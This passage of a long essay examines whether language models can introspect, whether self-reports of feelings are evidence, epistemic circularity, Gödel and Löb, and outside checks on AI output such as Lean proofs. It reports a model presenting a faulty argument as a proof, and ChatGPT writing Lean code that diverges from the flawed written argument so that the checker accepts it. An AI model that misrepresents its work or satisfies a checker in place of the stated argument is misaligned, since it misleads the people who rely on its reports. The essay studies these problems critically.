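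The released model could report the injection's location, and had learned to do so before any posttraining. But this doesn't show that it could report on its reasoning or on other parts of its computation. A probe located the injection 37.2% of the time even in the untrained network, whose weights were random. A large disturbance at one sentence apparently spreads to later tokens in any network with this design. A model could learn to detect this trace without being able to inspect anything else about itself.

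When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, the released model's score fell to 37.7%. Testing only layer 6 would have underestimated what the model could do, but the 89.6% score overestimates its performance in other conditions, since the researchers chose that setting partly because the model did best there. The probe still located 83.1% of the injections at layer 6, so most of the information was available, though the model may not have used the same features as the probe.

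Researchers have to intervene on a model's components to find out how it produces such answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text or made no change. Three small models had to give the position's label or answer "none". On average, the three models located 54%, 44% and 66% of the injections.

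The researchers then found 32 "gate heads" among each model's attention heads that influenced whether it reported an injection, and one or two "router heads" that influenced which position it named. Resetting the gate heads to their values from an undisturbed run suppressed the reports, even when the router heads still carried the location. When the researchers made the router heads attend to a different position, the model most often named that position instead of the true one.

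These results support grounding, because changing specific components that respond to the injection changed the reports. They also support internality, because only the first token of each answer counted. Zou and colleagues think that detecting an unusual internal change is a form of introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria, not an alternative to it. Both they and Singh and colleagues can accept the results about gate heads and router heads, but the two groups disagree about whether introspection also requires a separate second-order process.

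Reports that depend on the right mechanism can still be unreliable. In trials with no injection, LLaMA gave a false alarm 87% of the time when the labels were digits in shuffled order, but only 3% of the time when they were letters in their usual order.

### Could an outsider know as much?

A hungry person can feel that she is hungry, while other people have to infer it from what she does or says. Philosophers call this way of knowing one's own states privileged access. Researchers test for it in models by checking whether a model can report something about itself that an outsider couldn't infer from its visible text.

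Some apparent successes fail this test. A chatbot's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But Song and colleagues found that, whatever the setting, the model usually reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text.

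Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups by patterns in a model's activations. The model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. But in one version of the task, a simple classifier given only the words, before any layer of the network had processed them, did at least as well. In another version, Singh and colleagues chose groups that no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the model did little better than it would have by always picking the larger group.

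Binder and colleagues found better evidence of privileged access, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model may have run through each situation and noted the result, as a person can predict her order by imagining the menu. That uses information an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that models can have privileged access for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

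Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether models can use such access to control their states. They told a model to maximise a score while writing the same sentence 50 times. The model didn't know that the score came from a probe on its activations, such as one that measured how positive they were. A model that could sense and adjust its activations might have found out by trial and error what raised the score. In a typical case, the activations became more positive whether the researchers rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or gave random scores. Feedback had an effect in some other settings, but it was small and inconsistent. This doesn't rule out privileged access, because a model might be able to report a state that it can't control.

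Even an accurate report about a hidden state may not come from that state. A driver whose fuel gauge is broken can still report the fuel level correctly from the miles she has driven. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the term "causal bypass" for the equivalent in models, where a report can follow some other signal that usually varies with the state. Researchers can reduce this by training the model on cases where they have altered the state directly.

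In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't require knowing whether a report is true. They trained a model to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights for features such as noise and price. They never stated the weights or trained the model to report them. Early in training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports of the weights correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

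The model had therefore learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them. The researchers then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair described its preferences accurately. In each model, they compared the components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The average similarity (where 1 means identical) was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, which suggests that the accurate reports drew partly on the same information as the choices. A model that had memorised a true description of its preferences should score lower on this measure. But the researchers have tried the measure only on narrow, specially trained models.

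### Reports of feelings

If a chatbot writes "I feel uneasy", the sentence might correctly name some state of the network, but that alone doesn't make it evidence of that state. People have written many sentences like it, and a model trained on their text can produce one whether or not it feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem, because the model can reproduce the signs people use to recognise feelings in each other.

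How much a report should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the state is present:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | state) / P(report | no state).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a state of unease, and the model then writes that it is uneasy. If it would write this 80% of the time whether or not it has the state, the probability stays at 10%. If it would write this 80% of the time with the state and 20% without it, the probability rises to about 31%. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that models' statements about themselves are excellent evidence of where the statements came from. It adds that for such a statement to report the machine's own state, "I" has to refer to the machine that produces it. If a chatbot is playing a character, the statement may be about the character.

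Denials have the same problem. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each conversation, the model chose a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, responded to it, and then described in a final survey what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the conversations and gave denials in 18.0% of the final surveys. For GPT-5.1, the corresponding rates were 5% and 85%.

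DeTure argues that companies train models to deny inner states, which makes the models' other self-reports less trustworthy. DeTure infers this training from the models' answers, which another language model labelled. DeTure also says that models that deny having preferences still show them when they choose a prompt. But a model can consistently choose certain prompts without having a preference in the sense it denies. Even if companies do train these denials, that wouldn't be evidence that the models have feelings. If training would produce the denial whether or not a model had feelings, the ratio is again 1 and the denial isn't evidence for or against them.

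In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' reports of feelings with internal measurements. They had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters hold 100 conversations each. After every reply, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. They also built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To make the wellbeing probe, they told each model to act happy or sad and compared the resulting activations.

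Over the conversations, the ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while the probe scores for the same states fell. Even where ratings and probe scores had a clear positive relation, the probe score before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the score after it. Asking for a rating changed the activations and so may have disturbed the state being rated. A question about the length of the previous reply changed the activations just as much.

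When Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. So the ratings depended partly on internal states, but each was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and larger models did no better on this. These ratings have some grounding but little accuracy, unlike the description "I am a transformer", which is accurate but has no grounding.

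A defender of self-reports could object that the probes measure the mood a text expresses rather than a state the model is in. Martorell and Bianchi accept this possibility but argue that a rating is still a poor measure if it doesn't even match the mood of the model's last reply. They tested fairly small models and didn't let them reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

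### Could testing make such reports evidence?

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, agree that reports from current models are unreliable, but argue that better ones could be evidence. They propose training models to answer many questions about themselves that researchers can already answer, while limiting training that rewards particular claims about feelings. They hope the models would learn something like introspection and apply it to questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers would then check whether the reports stay the same across contexts and between similar models, are confident and hold up under challenge, and match internal measurements.

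Consistency is the weakest of these checks, because the sentence "I am a transformer" would pass it. Comparing reports with internal measurements is more useful. Suppose a certain internal state makes a model avoid some tasks. If strengthening that state also made the model report unease more often, and weakening it made the reports less frequent, the reports would be some evidence of the state. They would be better evidence if a prompt telling the model it was uneasy didn't change them.

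The hardest step is from questions with known answers to questions about feelings. A model that accurately reports its preferences about washing machines may have no comparable access to anything like unease. Even within concept injection, models that could detect a disturbance often couldn't name it. Perez and Long's proposal therefore needs evidence that accuracy carries over to new kinds of question. Researchers can collect this evidence by holding back whole subjects during training and testing the model on them later, but they can't check reports about feelings this way because nobody knows the correct answers.

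People can't check each other's reports of pain directly, but they accept them because they share similar bodies and similar causes of pain. A language model's reports lack that support, so more depends on the tests. How much a successful test would establish depends on one's theory of consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald mention the higher-order thought theory, on which access to one's own states may be enough for conscious experience. On that theory, evidence of a second-order state would bear directly on whether a model feels anything. Other theories require the right kind of body, and on those a model could report its internal states perfectly and still feel nothing.

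## Can any system establish its own reliability from the inside?

Nobody can check a chatbot's report of unease against a record of how it felt. A fuel gauge should be easier to check, because its owner can measure the fuel. But in Jonathan Vogel's example, Roxanne tries to check her gauge without measuring anything. In Barnett's version, she can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently, so the gauge is her only source of information about the fuel. She reasons like this:

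1. On the first day she sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She trusts it, so she believes that the tank is full.
3. She combines these two beliefs and concludes that the reading was correct.
4. On the second day the gauge reads "¼". She believes that the tank is a quarter full and concludes that this reading was correct too.
5. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and no wrong ones, so she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

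Suppose a driver checks her fuel gauge against the fuel level, but knows the level only from the gauge. After ten readings she counts ten correct and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It seems worthless because she would have counted ten correct readings even if the needle had jammed at "full". Titelbaum calls such a test a no-lose investigation, since it can support the gauge but can't count against it. Thomas Reid made a similar point in the eighteenth century when he wrote that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by taking his word for it.

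Every step nevertheless appears to be justified under reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, although she has no reason to think the gauge is. Her beliefs about the readings and the fuel are therefore justified. Combining two beliefs preserves truth, and generalising from a run of cases is normally good reasoning. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic* sets out the problem for a version of the theory that also requires the believer to have no defeaters, meaning evidence that undermines the belief. That condition doesn't help, because Roxanne has no evidence against her gauge.

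One repair is to forbid this type of reasoning altogether, as Jonathan Weisberg recommended. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a complete ban is unwarranted and that modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism. In the philosophy of science, Clark Glymour had allowed researchers to use one part of a theory to test another, provided that the data could have counted against the part being tested, a condition that Roxanne's method fails.

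Barnett thinks Roxanne's mistake comes earlier. In his view, nobody may rely on a questionable source about anything, including the source's own reliability. She therefore goes wrong as soon as she believes the tank is full. This explains why her conclusion seems no better than her starting point, but it would also fault ordinary drivers, most of whom have never tested a gauge.

### Cohen, Alston and Sosa on circularity

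Epistemic circularity is relying on a source to show that the same source is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it is a problem for far more than reliabilism. The problem starts with what *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup 2012) calls basic knowledge, which is knowledge that someone gets from a reliable source without already knowing that the source is reliable. If basic knowledge is possible, Roxanne's reasoning seems to turn it into knowledge of reliability too easily. If it is impossible, people have to know that their eyes are reliable before they can learn anything by looking, and it is hard to see how they could ever find that out.

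*Bootstrapping, evidentialist internalism, and rule circularity* (2013) recounts how Cohen criticised Vogel for aiming his example only at reliabilists. Internalists face the problem too if they hold that when something looks red, that alone justifies believing it is red. Someone could look at a series of coloured slides, believe that each has the colour it appears to have, and conclude that her colour vision has a perfect record. Cohen first suggested that people gain knowledge of particular facts and of a source's reliability together, once their beliefs are coherent. He later argued that people are entitled to assume their senses are reliable before they have any evidence for it.

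William Alston examined the corresponding argument about perception in 1986. Someone lists many cases in which she saw something correctly, and infers that perception is reliable. The argument isn't circular in the usual logical sense, because "perception is reliable" isn't among its premises, but she had to trust perception to get those premises. Alston concluded that the argument can justify its conclusion if perception really is reliable. He also recognised that this achieves little, because a fortune-teller could defend a crystal ball in the same way. In later work he turned to a practical defence, arguing that it is reasonable for people to keep using their established ways of forming beliefs because they have no less circular alternative.

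Ernest Sosa accepts circularity in defending the reliability of our own faculties. A thinker who uses her faculties to build a coherent picture of the world, including an account of why those faculties work, has reflective knowledge if they are in fact reliable. A fortune-teller with an equally coherent picture lacks this knowledge because her source is unreliable. Sosa thinks it is impossible to defend all our faculties without using any of them, so failing to do so is no defect.

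This is a reasonable answer about human faculties as a whole, but it doesn't excuse Roxanne, who could check her gauge with a measured can of fuel. Humans face her problem only when they try to vouch for all their faculties at once. Ordinarily they test one against another. A stick in water looks bent but feels straight, and a diary can contradict a memory. These tests also rely on human faculties, but they can reveal a disagreement. A check's location, inside or outside a person's head, matters less than whether it would go wrong in the same cases as the source it is checking.

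### How much is agreement worth?

People sometimes ask a language model the same question ten times and trust the answer because it never changes. Suppose that an answer is true with probability 0.8, and that all ten samples agree 90% of the time whether the answer is true or false. After they agree, the probability that it is true is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8.

The agreement has changed nothing, and any other rate of agreement would also change nothing if it were equal in both cases. Roxanne's ten successes are an extreme example, since her belief would agree with the reading every time, whether or not the gauge worked.

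Now suppose that the answer also goes through an outside check, which 95% of true answers and 5% of false ones pass. If the answer passes, the probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.76 / 0.77 ≈ 0.987.

If the answer fails, the probability that it is true drops to 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio between the rates at which true and false answers pass, here 19 to 1. If only half of true answers passed, a pass would be equally strong evidence as long as only about 2.6% of false answers passed.

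Self-consistency helps when errors vary between samples. If ten samples agree for 90% of true answers but only 30% of false ones, agreement raises the probability that an answer is true from 0.8 to 0.72 / 0.78, or about 0.92. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, relies on this. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025), its premise is that accurate answers tend to recur while hallucinations vary and contradict each other. A model with no information about Brenda Johnston's birthplace may well name a different city each time. A model that connects Barack Obama with Chicago is more likely to repeat the same wrong birthplace. If the remaining errors are all of this kind, another ten samples won't expose them.

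*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats hallucination detection as a problem in statistical hypothesis testing and proposes a method that combines several tests. An extra test helps most when it catches errors the others miss, and checking whether it does requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

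Mathematical results may not settle whether a system can establish its own reliability. The relevant results include the theorem that Luke, the logic student, wrongly credited to Peano.

They concern formal theories, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them. Let T be a consistent theory, meaning one that proves no contradiction. Suppose also that a program could list its axioms and that it includes a modest amount of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that for each sentence φ, T contains a sentence Prov(φ) that is true exactly when T proves φ. The main results are:

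- **Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.** There is a sentence in T's language that T neither proves nor refutes. (Gödel's 1931 version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)
- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** T does not prove "not Prov(0 = 1)", the sentence that expresses T's own consistency.
- **Löb's theorem (1955).** If T proves "Prov(φ) → φ", then T proves φ.

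"Prov(φ) → φ" means that if T proves φ, then φ is so. It is one small piece of the claim that T is sound, in other words that everything T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove such a piece only for sentences that it proves anyway. The proof is short:

1. Gödel's coding makes it possible to build a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "Prov(ψ) → φ".
2. Given a proof of ψ, T could also prove "Prov(ψ) → φ" and, by checking the proof, "Prov(ψ)". Together these yield φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ)".
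3. Suppose that T proves "Prov(φ) → φ". It follows that T proves "Prov(ψ) → φ".
4. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore also proves "Prov(ψ)".
5. From "Prov(ψ)" and "Prov(ψ) → φ", T proves φ.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. A theory that proved its own consistency would prove "Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

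A different theory can prove that T is consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, using a form of induction that Peano arithmetic can't justify. Anyone who doubts the theory can also doubt Gentzen's induction. A proof of consistency within T would be no better evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. An unreliable source would therefore pass this test, as it would in Roxanne's investigation.

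The theorems don't apply directly to a neural network. They are about all the consequences of a set of axioms, whereas a network's answers don't include all the consequences of those answers, as Llama-3's answers about the platypus showed. Its answers can contradict each other without including every possible sentence. A network's reliability is also a rate of success on some range of questions, not the truth of infinitely many theorems. A network can print "95% of my answers are right", and this may be true.

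A network's output on 1,000 fixed questions is the result of a long but finite calculation, so Peano arithmetic could in principle prove that 950 of the answers match a given answer key. It can't prove that the key is correct about the world or that next year's questions will resemble the old ones. These limits don't depend on Gödel's or Löb's theorems.

Löb's theorem applies to a program that, unlike current language models, acts only on what it can prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in 2013 that such a program would have trouble approving a successor that used the same theory, because it couldn't prove in general that whatever the successor proved was true.

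### Detecting hallucinations automatically

Karbasi and colleagues ask a question closer to practice, whether a program could determine automatically that a language model hallucinates. Their mathematical model has these parts:

- a collection of possible worlds, each of which is a set of true statements;
- one real world, K, which belongs to the collection, though the detector doesn't start with the information which one it is;
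- G, the set of statements that the language model can produce.

The language model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step, the detector receives one more true statement, can check whether the model produces certain other statements, and then guesses whether the model hallucinates. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some step onwards.

The first theorem in "(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" concerns a detector that learns only from true statements. For a given collection of possible worlds, such a detector can reliably tell whether a language model hallucinates if and only if some program could identify the real world from true statements alone. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which collections allow this, and few do.

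A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose a language model produces statements numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some n. A detector is shown only true statements and must work out whether the model hallucinates. Someone shows it statement 1 over and over. If no other statement is true, the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually guess that it does. The person then shows it statement 2, waits for the same guess, and goes on to statement 3. If this continues forever, the detector sees every statement, so they are all true and the model doesn't hallucinate, even though the detector has guessed infinitely often that it does.

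The paper's own example contains a mistake, though it doesn't affect the theorem. The example's worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and Karbasi and colleagues say that no detector exists for them. But the smallest number in each world identifies it, so a detector can rely on the smallest number it has seen so far.

The second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that detection is possible for every collection the framework covers if the detector is also given false statements labelled as false. The detector simply looks for a labelled falsehood that the model produces, and reports hallucination once it finds one.

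This result depends on the strong assumptions that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label and that the detector has unlimited computing power. The detector also succeeds only "in the limit", and nothing indicates when it has reached the right answer. A report of hallucination is final, but a report of none may only mean that the relevant label hasn't arrived yet. Karbasi and colleagues leave open what happens when some labels are wrong and how many labels a detector would need. They also suggest studying whether a program could detect that the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. That would be more useful, since we already know that current models sometimes make mistakes.

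The paper uses the second theorem to help explain why training with human feedback has been so valuable. This explanation goes further than the theorem, because human raters label a tiny share of possible statements and sometimes approve convincing falsehoods. The negative theorem better supports the modest conclusion that true examples alone usually contain too little information to expose a model's errors, so the missing information must come from elsewhere. The probes that separate right answers from wrong ones also depend on researchers' labels.

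### Three outside checks

The most familiar outside check uses held-out labels, which are known answers to questions left out of training. If a model gets 950 of 1,000 such questions right, its success rate on similar questions is probably between about 93.5% and 96.5%. That rate describes the model as a whole rather than any single answer, and it may not hold for different kinds of questions, as the pneumonia network's results in Indiana showed.

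Retrieval can check a single answer against a document, but the check works only if the document is right and didn't come from the same kind of source as the answer. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit, led by Maxim Topaz, of papers indexed in the medical database PubMed. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A program that searched published reference lists for an invented paper might find it.

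Formal proof is stricter but applies to much less. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

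OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, the model had presented a faulty argument as a proof, and someone had to catch it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but is worried about those without Lean proofs. Another mathematician, Kevin Buzzard, looked through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

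The manuscripts without Lean proofs deserve somewhat less trust than the collection as a whole. Suppose that 90% of the main results are correct, including all of the 42% with Lean proofs. Out of every 100 results, 58 are then unchecked and 48 of those are correct, or about 83%. The 90% is invented, and the drop would be smaller if more of the results were correct. At 99%, about 98% of the unchecked results would be correct.

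Another model's opinion is a weaker check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the best-known results, called it "a serious hallucination". Nobody can judge how reliable this verdict is without knowing how often GPT-5.6 Sol rejects correct proofs.

In August, OpenAI had instead published ten results, each with a Lean proof. Quartz (2026) reports that none of these proofs used "sorry", the Lean keyword that lets an author skip a step. Later in the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI announced a result about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it. Outsiders cannot check that proof until OpenAI releases it.

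### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

A Lean proof establishes the statement its author typed, which may not be the theorem they had in mind. In Lean's standard library, dividing by zero gives zero, so some formulas that textbooks would reject can be proved there. A reader also has to check for added axioms, because Lean accepts whatever follows from them.

The written argument may also differ from the one that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was still wrong.

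They attribute this to the way such translations usually work. The model keeps revising its Lean code until the checker accepts it, and the checker tests only whether the code proves the theorem. If the original argument has a gap, the model can succeed only by departing from that argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for this solution. To bound the first m derivatives of one function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code derives a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain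 a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger bound can't cite the Lean code in its support, and has to check the written argument herself. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, though people can still compare a particular paper with its code. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker meant to help with this comparison by reporting which definitions a formal proof unfolds. The paper says that agreement in such reports can't establish that the two arguments correspond.

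Lean doesn't assess whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. A Lean proof also verifies only one theorem, not the reliability of the model that produced the proof, so having Lean proofs for 42% of the main results doesn't show that the arguments for the rest are correct.

Lean has to be reliable too. Its core checker is small enough for people to inspect, and independent programs can recheck its proofs, which guards against programming errors. These checks don't show that Lean's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can't prove this itself unless the logic is inconsistent. In 2019, Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of an earlier version is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. Most mathematicians who work with those axioms trust them, partly because no one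 has found a contradiction in decades of use.
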